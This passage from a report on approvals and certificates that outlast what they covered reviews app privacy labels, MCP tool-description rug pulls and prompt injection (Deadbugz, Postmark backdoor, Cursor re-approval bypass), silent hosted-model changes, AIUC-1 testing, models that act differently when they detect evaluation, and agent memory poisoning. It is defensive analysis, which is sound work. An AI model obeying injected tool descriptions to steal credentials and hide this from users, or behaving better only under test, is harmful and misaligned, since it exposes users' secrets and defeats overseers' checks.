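An unchanged label is wrong only if the app's data practices have changed or the label was wrong from the start, so the 98% figure is not an error rate. Most updates fix bugs or alter the design, and may not affect data collection. An app that has never collected data should keep its original "Data Not Collected" label.

There is good evidence that many labels were wrong from the start. The removal company U-Haul labelled its app "Data Not Collected" for at least ten months, although the app kept customers' accounts and took payments. U-Haul corrected the label in May 2022 but still omitted contact and payment details. Balash and colleagues also found that developers chose "Data Not Collected" for half of the apps that needed a label to release a version, compared with about 42% of the apps they labelled voluntarily. Some developers probably picked the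 quickest answer.

Ali and colleagues used language models to compare labels with the privacy policies of 474,669 apps and found that 97% of apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy that indicated otherwise. Some of these labels may still be accurate, because developers often copy a broad policy from a template or use the same one for several apps. Tests of what apps do provide stronger evidence. Balash and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and colleagues that checked the labels of 5,102 apps against their data flows and found that 67% failed to disclose their data collection accurately.

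Google's equivalent labels, introduced in 2022, have similar problems. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes research that found under-reporting, over-reporting, and frequent disagreement between an app's labels in the two stores. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites work that attributes some of the errors to Google's abstract definitions and a lack of tools to help developers.

Counting the labels that were once accurate and later became inaccurate is harder. Researchers could do it by recording what successive versions of an app send over the network and comparing each with its label at the time. Alsahdi and colleagues didn't measure network traffic, so their study can't distinguish these labels from ones that were wrong from the start. They tested whether revised labels matched the app's privacy policy better than the old ones. For the main types of data use, 11,596 apps moved closer to their policy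 and 9,942 moved further away, but for the detailed categories, more apps moved away than moved closer. Privacy policies are an unreliable standard, as the developers admitted, but these results give no reason to assume that a recently changed label is more accurate than an old one.

A correction may not reach the people it affects. Balash and colleagues note that users who have already installed an app receive no notice when its label changes. Someone who chose an app because its label listed no data collection would have to return to the store to learn that the label now lists tracking.

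### Removal and scanning on users' phones

Like an extension store, an app store receives every packaged update, so it doesn't depend on the developer to report that the software has changed. It can also stop distributing a harmful app immediately, but that alone doesn't remove the app from phones that already have it.

Android deals with those copies through Google Play Protect, a scanner built into the system. Google says it checks apps at installation and scans the phone periodically afterwards. If it finds a harmful app, it can warn the user, disable the app or remove it automatically. Google says the service scans more than 350 billion apps a day, which must count the same apps many times. That would be about 125 apps per device per day across the 2.8 billion devices that Google's related fraud protection covers, or perhaps one daily check of everything installed. Google (2023) also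 introduced a code-level scan for apps that Play Protect has never scanned before.

Apple can also block apps on phones themselves. It reported blocking 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its approved channels.

If Google identifies a malicious app, Play Protect can find and disable it on each phone, even if the owner hasn't heard about it. A paper certificate has no such mechanism, so customers had to trace the products affected by ROCA themselves. A daily scan could cut the time between discovery and removal to about a day.

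But discovery may take much longer. iRecorder contained spyware for about seven months or more before Google removed it, even though Play Protect was presumably scanning many of the affected phones throughout. Scanning an app's code also won't necessarily reveal what instructions a server will send it later. And the service may reduce users' privacy, since Google may receive information about the phone's network connections and installed apps.

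The stores make much less use of their position with privacy labels. Apple already gives developers a tool that generates a privacy report from an app's components. Alsahdi and colleagues suggest that Apple compare this report with the label at each submission, when the developer has to deal with Apple anyway, and point out any inconsistency. The comparison could catch a developer who adds an advertising component and forgets to update the label. It wouldn't catch one who hides data collection on purpose, or show what happens to data once it reaches a server.

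## Agent tools: approvals that outlast what was approved

An inaccurate privacy label doesn't change how an app runs, but an AI agent uses the descriptions of its tools to decide which tool to call and what to send. Many agents receive these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In July, the project that maintains MCP reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

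Users often approve an MCP server once, when they first connect to it. The user is both the reviewer and the relying party. The approval can stay in force long after the server has changed.

### How an agent finds and uses a tool

The client is the program in which the agent runs, such as a code editor or a chat app. The server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as sending email or searching a database. A local server runs on the user's computer, usually from a downloaded package. A remote server runs on its provider's computers, and the client reaches it at a web address.

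The client first asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The client passes these definitions to the language model along with the user's request. For example, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, adds the definitions of all available tools to the model's prompt, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*.

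Suppose the user asks the model to refund a customer €50. The model picks a tool called "refund" and fills in the customer number and the amount. The client sends this call to the server, which makes the refund and returns a result. The model then uses the result to write its reply or choose its next step.

The model usually works from the tool's definition without seeing the server's code. If the definition gives the unit as euros, the agent sends 50 to refund €50. If a maintainer then mistakenly changes "euros" to "cents" in the description, the agent sends 5000, and the unchanged code refunds €5,000. If the description is stored in a separate file, a content hash of the program would not change.

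An attacker can also put instructions unrelated to the tool in its description. Definitions from different servers often end up in the same prompt, so text from one server can affect how the agent uses another's tools. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 (Fogel, *Deadbugz*, 2026). The description of a harmless-looking tool later changed to make the agent send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, trusted connection. Such an attack can fail if the model ignores the instructions or the client blocks the action.

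These changes are easier to make on a remote server. To change a local server, an attacker normally has to get a new version onto the user's computer. The operator of a remote server can change its code and definitions for every user at once without releasing a package, so a client can send the same request to the same address and get a different response.

### The specification lets definitions change

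The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, released in July 2026, allows a server's list of tools to change over time. According to its page on tools, a server that supports change notices "should" send one to clients that have asked for them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement.

The July release also requires servers to attach a freshness hint to each list of tools, according to Model Context Protocol's summary of the changes. The hint gives how many milliseconds the client can reuse its stored copy. With a value of 3,600,000, a client could wait an hour before fetching the list again. This saves network traffic, but the next copy may contain new tool descriptions that go straight to the model.

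Neither feature requires the client to ask the user for approval again. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, wrote in spring 2026 that the specification had no built-in way to track changed definitions or require re-approval, and the July summary lists no such addition. The notices also come from the server, so a dishonest operator can withhold them. To detect changes, a client has to save the approved definitions and compare them with each new copy. The specification recommends that servers list unchanged tools in the same order each time. This is meant to save computing costs, but it also makes content hashes easier to compare.

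The specification relies more on people approving individual actions. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them. If a changed tool description steers an agent towards a password file, a user who reads the request could stop it. But Microsoft's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns developers not to assume that every call prompts the user, because approval also depends on company policy and on what the user has already approved.

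The rule for the first connection is firmer. If a client lets users set up a local server with one click, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires the client to show the full command and get the user's explicit approval before running it.

### How clients handle a change

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, blocks servers defined in a shared project until the user approves them. Anthropic also explains that, once connected, Claude Code accepts change notices and can update the available tools without reconnecting. This is convenient when an honest developer adds a tool, but the tool definitions in use may no longer match those the server offered when the user approved it.

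In VS Code, a project's MCP settings inherit the user's trust in the project folder. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users to review these settings, including changes made by other people, before trusting the project. It gives similar advice about skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for particular tasks. This is reasonable advice for a team that reviews every change to its shared files, but it doesn't help with new definitions from a remote server, because those never appear in the project.

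Cursor, another code editor built around AI, has had the opposite problem. In *MCP Server doesn't update*, a thread on Cursor's forum, an apparent staff member explains that the button for reloading a server doesn't reliably pick up edited descriptions. Users had to quit and reopen the program to load the changes, so the bug in effect pinned the old descriptions by accident.

Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients didn't ask for approval again when a tool's description changed. Clients have had a year to improve, so the finding doesn't reliably show how many still behave this way. Microsoft still advises developers whose servers change their tools to test each version of its Copilot assistant separately, because the versions may refresh their tool lists differently.

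### The counterfeit Postmark package

Postmark is a service companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. It had published code for an MCP server on GitHub, but not on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". The security company Koi found that the package worked normally for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

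Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the backdoor, and OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The number of victims is much less certain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected by guessing that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day.

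The first step of that estimate is doubtful. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package was removed, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. Download counts can also include repeat installations and automated scans. Anyone who stayed on an earlier version would not have had the backdoor.

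The malicious version came out on 17 September 2025, and Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies could go on sending out emails until their users removed them, because npm had no way to disable them remotely, as Google can with a malicious Chrome extension.

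Two checks were missing. Verifying the publisher would have exposed the impersonation at the first version, when the code was still harmless. A reviewer comparing 1.0.16 with the previous version would have had only one added line to read. Koi's software flagged the change in behaviour, but only after the release was public.

Having the user approve each email wouldn't have helped. The server added the extra recipient after receiving the agent's request, so a user who checked the request would have seen only the intended recipient and message. The agent would have received the usual confirmation that the email was sent.

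### Approval tied to a name in Cursor

The second case is a flaw in Cursor. A shared project can contain a settings file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, but tied the approval only to the entry's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that someone who could edit the file could replace an approved harmless command with a malicious one, which Cursor would run without asking each time the user opened the project.

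The researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days later. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt.

The official record contains no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 4 August 2025, that lists exploitation as "none". To use the flaw, an attacker needed permission to change the project's files or some other way to write to the user's computer. The flaw is therefore less dangerous for someone working alone than for a team with many contributors, where one stolen account could give an attacker this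 access.

The fix correctly ties approval to the contents of the entry, but it covers only the entry itself. Many entries contain just the name of a package or the address of a remote server. If an entry tells the computer to run the latest version of a package, the entry's text stays the same when a malicious version comes out. Stricter approval in Cursor therefore might not have stopped the Postmark backdoor, which appeared less than two months later.

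### Deadbugz

On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 proposed changes to unrelated AI and developer projects in 74 minutes. Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, reports that 17 of them would have added a remote MCP server called "productivity-suite" to the projects' settings. Four would have run a hidden file on the user's computer, and two were submissions to directories or lists. Pillar named the campaign Deadbugz.

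The server offered one tool to format text and another to summarise it, and both worked. After each client's third tool call, it kept the tools' names but sent new descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and other credentials and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who connected, read the definitions and tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong.

The server's code didn't have to change for the definitions to change, because the harmful text was in the program from the start, much like the dormant code in the ModHeader extension. The code was public, so a reviewer could have found the trigger by reading it. The operator of another remote server might publish harmless code but run something else, and a client would have no easy way to tell.

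The current specification forbids a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of other requests on the connection. Deadbugz broke this rule. The rule won't deter an attacker, but it gives clients a good reason to treat descriptions that change just after a tool call as suspicious. Legitimate servers can still update their tools at any time, so the timing alone would not prove an attack.

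The campaign was real, but Fogel reports no victims. At the time of the review, 19 of the 23 proposals were closed and four were still open, and none had been accepted through GitHub's merge function. A project could have copied the change in by hand, but there is no sign that any did. Pillar confirmed the switch by sending the server harmless text. This test showed what the server returned, but not how many agents would have obeyed it.

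As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no confirmed attack of this kind with named victims. Deadbugz is strong evidence that attackers are now trying changed definitions, but it doesn't show that they have succeeded. The Postmark case is better evidence of harm, but it involved an ordinary malicious software update.

Fogel recommends that clients save a fingerprint of the tool definitions at approval and ask for approval again before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. The fingerprint would also need to cover ready-made prompts, a separate MCP feature, because the Deadbugz server sent harmful instructions through them too. Clients should also enforce their own limits on sensitive actions, such as reading credentials, whatever a server's description contains. These limits would still help if a user approved a malicious change by mistake.

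### Where each change would show up

A client could compare the package, the settings entry or the definitions with the approved copy. The table shows which comparison would reveal each change.

| Change | Package | Settings entry | Tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmark backdoor | Yes | Only if the entry includes the version | Probably not |
| Replaced command in Cursor | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
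| Deadbugz remote server | No package to compare | No | Yes |
| Remote server that changes only its code | No package to compare | No | No |

The last row is the hardest to deal with. If the Postmark attacker had run a remote server, they could have added the backdoor without publishing a new version on npm or changing the definitions. Users might have found out only from a copied email or from the provider's records. Clients that compare definitions would catch attacks like Deadbugz, but could push attackers towards changing remote code instead.

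### What the official registry keeps fixed

Users can also find servers through directories, and the MCP project runs an official registry, which is still in preview. Each entry has a version, and publishers can't edit a version's details after publishing it. Under the Model Context Protocol's versioning rules, they have to submit a new version to make corrections.

For a remote server, though, the fixed entry is little more than a web address. Suppose version 1.2.0 of a calendar tool points to a server on the developer's website. The developer can rewrite the server the next day and leave the entry at 1.2.0. The project recommends matching the entry's version to the remote service's, but a developer might forget to update it or leave it unchanged to hide a change to the server.

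The registry checks that the publisher controls the account or web domain in the server's name, but not the address where the server runs. According to the Model Context Protocol page on remote servers, a publisher who proves control of example.com can list a server at an address on a different domain. Several publishers can also list the same address under different names. A verified name is therefore weak evidence of who operates the server, and it doesn't indicate whether the server's code is safe.

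The Model Context Protocol registry leaves security scanning of server code to others, according to its documentation. Its *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The project removes malware when it learns of it, but keeps servers with known security vulnerabilities. It expects more thorough moderation from package registries such as npm and from directories built on its registry, such as GitHub's. But npm was hosting the counterfeit Postmark package when Koi found it, so package registries don't catch everything.

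Removing a server from the registry is also a weak safeguard. The registry marks the server as "deleted" but normally keeps its details available. Other directories may then drop it from their own lists, but users who have already connected may not be told. Model Context Protocol states that publishers currently have no way to delete or unpublish a server, so even honest publishers can't withdraw a faulty one themselves.

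| Part of a remote server | Fixed when the entry is published? | Does a change require a new registry version? |
|---|---|---|
| Version number and listed address | Yes | Yes |
| Tool definitions sent to clients | No | No |
| Code on the provider's computers | No | No |

A company that runs its own directory could review servers much more strictly. It could save the definitions it approved and reject a server whose definitions no longer matched. But it would still have the same problem described in the last row of the table, because a developer can replace the code on a remote server even after a thorough review. The company would have to test the server's behaviour repeatedly or get proof of which code is running.

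### How often do honest definitions change?

Whether clients can reasonably ask for approval after every change depends on how often honest developers change their tools. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* reports that most alerts come from ordinary updates. In its example, a maintainer rewords three descriptions when updating a package from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0. A content hash can't distinguish this from an attack. The report gives an impression from practice and no count, but this is what one would expect of software that is still developing quickly.

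Suppose a company uses 100 servers and each changes its definitions once a month. Reviewing those 1,200 changes a year at two minutes each would take 40 hours, which most companies of that size could manage. Staying attentive would be harder, because if one change in the year is malicious, the reviewer will probably have approved hundreds of harmless ones before reaching it. Showing only the words that changed would make the task easier, as it would for browser extensions.

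The trackr.live article suggests sending changes with a new version number to a re-approval queue and reserving security alerts for other changes. This would reduce alerts, but an attacker can also raise the version number, as the Postmark attacker did. The queue helps only if somebody reads the changes before users receive them.

An outside service could help watch for changes. PolicyLayer keeps records on about 32,000 servers. It looks for new package versions on npm every ten minutes and contacts live remote servers every hour, then rescans those that have changed. Data like this could show how often definitions change and how many of the changes are harmful. Eight days passed between the malicious Postmark release and Koi's report. An hourly check would detect a change much sooner, although detecting a change is easier than recognising it as malicious.

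But a service that only requests the list of tools could miss an attack like Deadbugz. That server counted each client's calls separately, so a monitor that never called a tool would have kept receiving the harmless descriptions. The monitor could make a few test calls, but an attacker could then wait for the hundredth call instead of the third. The user's own client is better placed to catch this, because it receives the same definitions as the agent and can compare them with the approved ones before the model sees them.

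## Hosted agents: models, prompts and memory that change separately

An agent's behavior depends on more than its tools. For example, a hosted agent that answers customers' questions for an online shop runs on its provider's computers, so the shop has no copy to pin. A language model writes the replies and chooses the actions. The system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation, contains standing instructions on how to treat customers. Permissions limit which records the agent can open and how much it can refund. The agent also looks up the shop's policies in documents, keeps a memory of earlier conversations, and has safety filters that block some messages. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name.

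### Who can change each part

The model's developer, the agent's developer and the shop may be three different companies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU law treats the model and the agent built on it as separate objects, whose providers can have different obligations.

| Part of the agent | Who can usually change it | What a certificate could name |
|---|---|---|
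| Model | Its developer or the company hosting it | A version identifier |
| System prompt | The agent's developer | A content hash |
| Tools | Each tool's provider | Content hashes of the tool definitions |
| Permissions | The customer's administrators | A list of what the agent may read and do |
| Retrieved data | Anyone who can edit the documents | The sources, but hardly their daily contents |
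| Memory | The agent and its users | Rules for what the agent may store |
| Safety filters | The model's or the agent's developer | Versions and settings |

A certificate could therefore record most of an agent as it was on the day of the test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs a certification scheme for agents, recommends recording all of these parts for important systems. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, adds that assessing the model alone can't show whether the finished agent is properly controlled.

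The model is the hardest part to identify exactly, because customers can't compute a content hash of a model that stays on the provider's computers. The software security group OWASP has drafted controls for this in *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. Under the draft, companies would list the hosted models they depend on, log the exact identifier the provider returns, and re-evaluate high-risk uses when the provider changes the model. This works if the provider announces its changes, but the log won't show a change if the provider replaces the model and keeps returning the same identifier.

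### How often do hosted models change without notice?

Some unannounced changes have become public because they went wrong. In 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X had three incidents involving a modified system prompt, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

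A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT that were openly labelled as different. Researchers have since looked for unannounced changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs send requests to hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested a single token, a word or part of a word. The endpoints also returned the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the previous day's and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range.

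They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a model has a 58% chance of changing at least once during a one-year certificate. The rate varied a good deal between providers. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the observation time was so short that the true rate there could be as high as 0.4 a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which several companies may host under the same name.

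No provider confirmed any of the changes the researchers asked about. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. Some changes were probably harmless, such as one where the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), has better confirmation for one of its cases. Its method needs only the returned text. The researchers searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each such prompt, then three more each day. If the two tokens are equally likely, three identical answers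 to one prompt would occur by chance a quarter of the time, so the researchers averaged over several prompts and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days.

Eight of the 53 endpoints changed in this way within 23 days. One belonged to the hosting company Together AI, whose public changelog shows it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer's program could have kept requesting the old model by name while receiving answers from the new one. The rate of change is higher than in the earlier study, but the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so the difference doesn't show that changes are becoming more common.

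Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring of this kind would cost an average of only $0.52 per endpoint per year. But both methods react to new hardware or software as well as to new models, and neither shows whether a change matters to the user. They are best used to decide when a fuller examination is needed.

### A test for substituted models, step by step

A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, which no single answer would reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this partial substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can use the test only on open-weight models.

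The auditor begins by sending 200 different prompts and collecting one response to each. The local copy of the model then scores each response by how surprising its tokens are. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with a 50% probability scores 0.7 and one with a 1% probability scores 4.6. The auditor adds up the surprise across the response and compares it with what the model's own writing would normally produce:

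z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

A response with a z score above 3 is very unusual for the advertised model. But honest providers use different settings, which can make all their responses look somewhat unusual. The main setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The auditor therefore tries 151 temperatures and keeps the one at which the 200 z scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the shift shared by all the responses and leaves the unusual individual responses that another model would produce.

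Finally, the auditor counts the responses that still have a z above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor generates honest responses with the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates thousands of audits. The threshold is high enough that at most 5% of these audits exceed it under any configuration.

The researchers tried this on 26 real endpoints that they judged honest from the providers' documentation and a short technical check. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real responses from substitute models with responses from the advertised one. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B with providers' default settings, when a substitute answered 10% of the 200 requests.

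| Substitute model | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 0% |

The last result didn't improve with 400 requests, and raising the substituted share to 25% brought detection to only 7%. The test is very good at detecting an unrelated model but can miss a closely related one. This is a serious weakness for checking certificates, because an ordinary model update replaces one release with a closely related one.

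Daily testing of an endpoint with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would also produce about 25 false alarms a year. If test results were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the rate to about 0.5%, but a substitution that one test detects 69% of the time would then trigger both alarms only 48% of the time.

### Safety after further training or new tools

A model that has changed may be no less safe, but there is reason to check. A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues found that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the people doing the training don't intend it. For example, a shop that trains a model on its own sales conversations might make it more willing to help with fraud. The study is a reason to repeat safety tests after training, but the models it tested are now old, so it is a poor guide to how often current models would fail those tests.

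A common proposal for saving money, which AIUC recommends, is to reassess only the parts of a system affected by a change, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is reasonable when an administrator raises a refund limit, but much harder to justify after further training, which typically alters weights throughout the model and can affect answers on unrelated subjects.

The size of a change to a model's weights may not be a good guide either. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found it hard to detect LoRA, a popular and cheaper form of further training, because it alters the weights far less than full training does. They didn't test whether the models' safety behaviour changed, but a small change in the weights could matter if it affected whether the model refused dangerous requests.

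New tools can make old test results irrelevant even when the model hasn't changed. If an agent without a refund tool wrongly tells a customer that a refund is due, an employee can still refuse to pay it. With the tool, the agent can pay the money itself. Tools can also be risky in combination, which testing each new tool separately would miss. An agent that can read private files may be acceptable, and so may one that can send email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files.

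### Continuous assurance for agents built by office staff

So far, the people looking for changes have been engineers and researchers, but employees who can't program now build many agents by describing what they want. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes such an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When it began handling sensitive work, someone asked how the company would find out if it stopped working correctly and who would be warned, and nobody knew.

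Levy and Berger sort the ways such agents fail into nine classes. The model may change or become unavailable, a tool may return errors, or the agent may lose access to its documents or find only old ones. Permissions may expire, the output may lack a required field, and a scheduled task may not run. The answers may also get worse without any error message. In the last two classes, the agent's owner has left the organisation or nobody has recorded that the agent exists.

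Their framework starts with a dependency map, which lists everything the agent needs, including its model, prompts, tools, documents and permissions, and whoever uses its output. The employee and the assurance software then turn this into a readiness contract, a short list of conditions that must hold before anyone relies on the agent. For an agent that extracts facts from technical documents, the contract might require that:

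- the documents and their search index are reachable;
- sample searches return current, relevant material;
- the tools run and return the expected fields;
- the output has the right structure;
- the agent has an owner and someone to contact about problems.

The software checks the contract on a schedule and after relevant changes. It reports any failure to the owner and suggests a repair. For important agents, it can also alert an administrator or restrict use until somebody fixes the problem.

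This is a practical design, and the employee's knowledge of the task goes directly into the checks. But the contract mainly tests whether an agent still works. The permissions check, for instance, confirms that the access the agent needs is still active, so an agent that had gained far too much access would pass. A company concerned about safety would need to add conditions on what the agent must not be able to do.

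The evidence is still slight. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, and tested it on six scenarios they had written. In all six, its conclusion matched the finding they had decided was right beforehand. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real failures, six successes would be consistent with an auditor that is wrong nearly 40% of the time. The researchers make no claim about detection rates or false alarms. The prototype also didn't run continuously, since that requires connecting it to a separate scheduler.

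The auditor handled missing evidence in a way worth copying. When it couldn't establish how fresh a document was, it reported the agent's readiness as unknown. When it couldn't inspect an agent's private settings, it did not call them verified and listed the evidence it would need. Most certificates have no way to show that something is unknown or unverified. But the auditor is also a hosted agent, so its own model could change between checks. Levy and Berger acknowledge this and suggest giving it a fixed set of tests too.

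### AIUC-1 and what happens between its tests

AIUC-1 is the best-developed certificate for agents. It covers particular agents, as Common Criteria covers particular products, but it also requires company policies like those a SOC 2 auditor examines. ISO 42001, which AI companies also advertise, covers how an organisation manages AI in general. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) recommends combining the two. Schellman was the first audit firm authorised to assess companies against AIUC-1, and BSI, another well-known certifier, now offers it too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

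According to Schellman, certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent with attacks and other difficult situations, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC makes the final decision on whether to issue the certificate. The auditor's independence is a useful safeguard, but AIUC still helps clients prepare for a test that it runs and judges itself.

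Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by a company that sells a customer service agent, says the certificate lasts 12 months and requires tests at least every three months to stay valid. The July 2026 version of the standard requires outside testers to check each quarter for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended subject, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls.

The rules for changes between tests are weaker. The company decides which changes need formal approval, names someone responsible for each, and keeps a record. It must test those changes internally before releasing them. Under the published requirements, a new model doesn't automatically suspend the certificate or bring forward the next outside test. If a company changed the model the day after a quarterly test, the new one could run for almost three months before an outsider tested it. If the model's provider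 made the change without telling anyone, the company wouldn't know there was a change to approve. At the average rate in the first study of silent changes, this would happen in about one of every five quarters.

AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board lists many changes that should prompt reassessment, including a new model version, system prompt, tool, permission or form of memory. But this advice is for banks and their regulators, and AIUC-1 doesn't impose the list on certified companies. Adding it to the standard would be an obvious improvement. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, already tells auditors of model providers to confirm that independent audits take place at least yearly and cover material changes. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, go further, recommending periodic audits combined with reviews after major changes and continuous automated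 monitoring.

Customers also need to know which agent a certificate covers. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, Cursor's security page listed AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2 and two ISO certificates by late August 2026. The page offered the documents on request, and a customer would need them to find out which of Cursor's features and models the testers had examined.

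Almost everything known about AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell the certification or hold it. Their descriptions of what it requires aren't evidence that it works. AIUC could provide such evidence by publishing how many agents fail their quarterly tests and how many certificates it has suspended. An independent researcher could then compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies, much as Edelman did with privacy seals.

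### Why passing the same tests again may not be enough

Schellman says that AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of test scenarios. An agent that does something harmful in one of every 2,000 situations has a 37% chance of passing all of 2,000 randomly chosen tests. If the testers choose 2,000 new situations each quarter, the chance that it passes all four rounds falls to 2%. If they repeat the original 2,000 and the agent responds in much the same way, the chance could stay close to 37%. A good scheme would use both repeated and new tests. Repeated tests are useful for detecting change, because a different result must come from the agent or from chance. New tests are better for finding faults that were there all along, and they are harder for a developer to prepare for.

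More tests won't help if the agent behaves differently when someone is testing it. Some models can recognise signs of an evaluation, such as an invented company or an unusually neat dilemma, and may then be more careful. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could also identify monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary users' requests. A realistic question is easier to write than a realistic test of an agent, which may need a convincing set of customers, orders and payments. Checking a sample of the agent's real actions avoids the problem, but finds harm only after it has occurred.

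Memory can also change an agent's behavior, even when every component with a version number stays the same. Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that a manager has approved refunds without a receipt, and the agent stores this as a fact. It may then apply the rule for months. If testers use a fresh copy with an empty memory, it will pass. They could copy the agent's real memory instead, but an agent that keeps separate memories for 10,000 customers has 10,000 different states, and the copies would contain private information.

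Limits that don't depend on what the agent remembers are easier to certify. If the payment system rejects any refund above €100 without an employee's approval, the limit holds whatever the customer has persuaded the agent to believe. Nannini and colleagues also favour restricting an agent's privileges outside the model. A certificate could state the €100 limit, and a reviewer could check it after every change by requesting a refund of €101.

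## Website certificates: shorter validity and automatic renewal

Website certificates depend on a claim that is about as easy to recheck as a refund limit. Because that claim can go out of date, the companies behind the certificates have started testing it more often and making each certificate expire sooner.

A website certificate is a file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. An issuer, also called a certificate authority, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. When a browser opens an address beginning with "https", the site sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The browser then checks the issuer's signature, the domain name and the expiry date. If these checks pass, the browser has an encrypted connection to someone who holds the key and who controlled the domain when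 the issuer last checked.

### A narrow claim that still goes out of date

A certificate shows that a site's operator controls its web address, not that the site is honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address controls that address, so a certificate for it is accurate. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, looked up 762 Danish phishing sites in a database of certificates. They found certificates for 35% of them, compared with about 40% of little-visited sites and 88% of popular ones. The database was incomplete, so the true shares may be higher. No single feature of a certificate reliably identified a phishing site.

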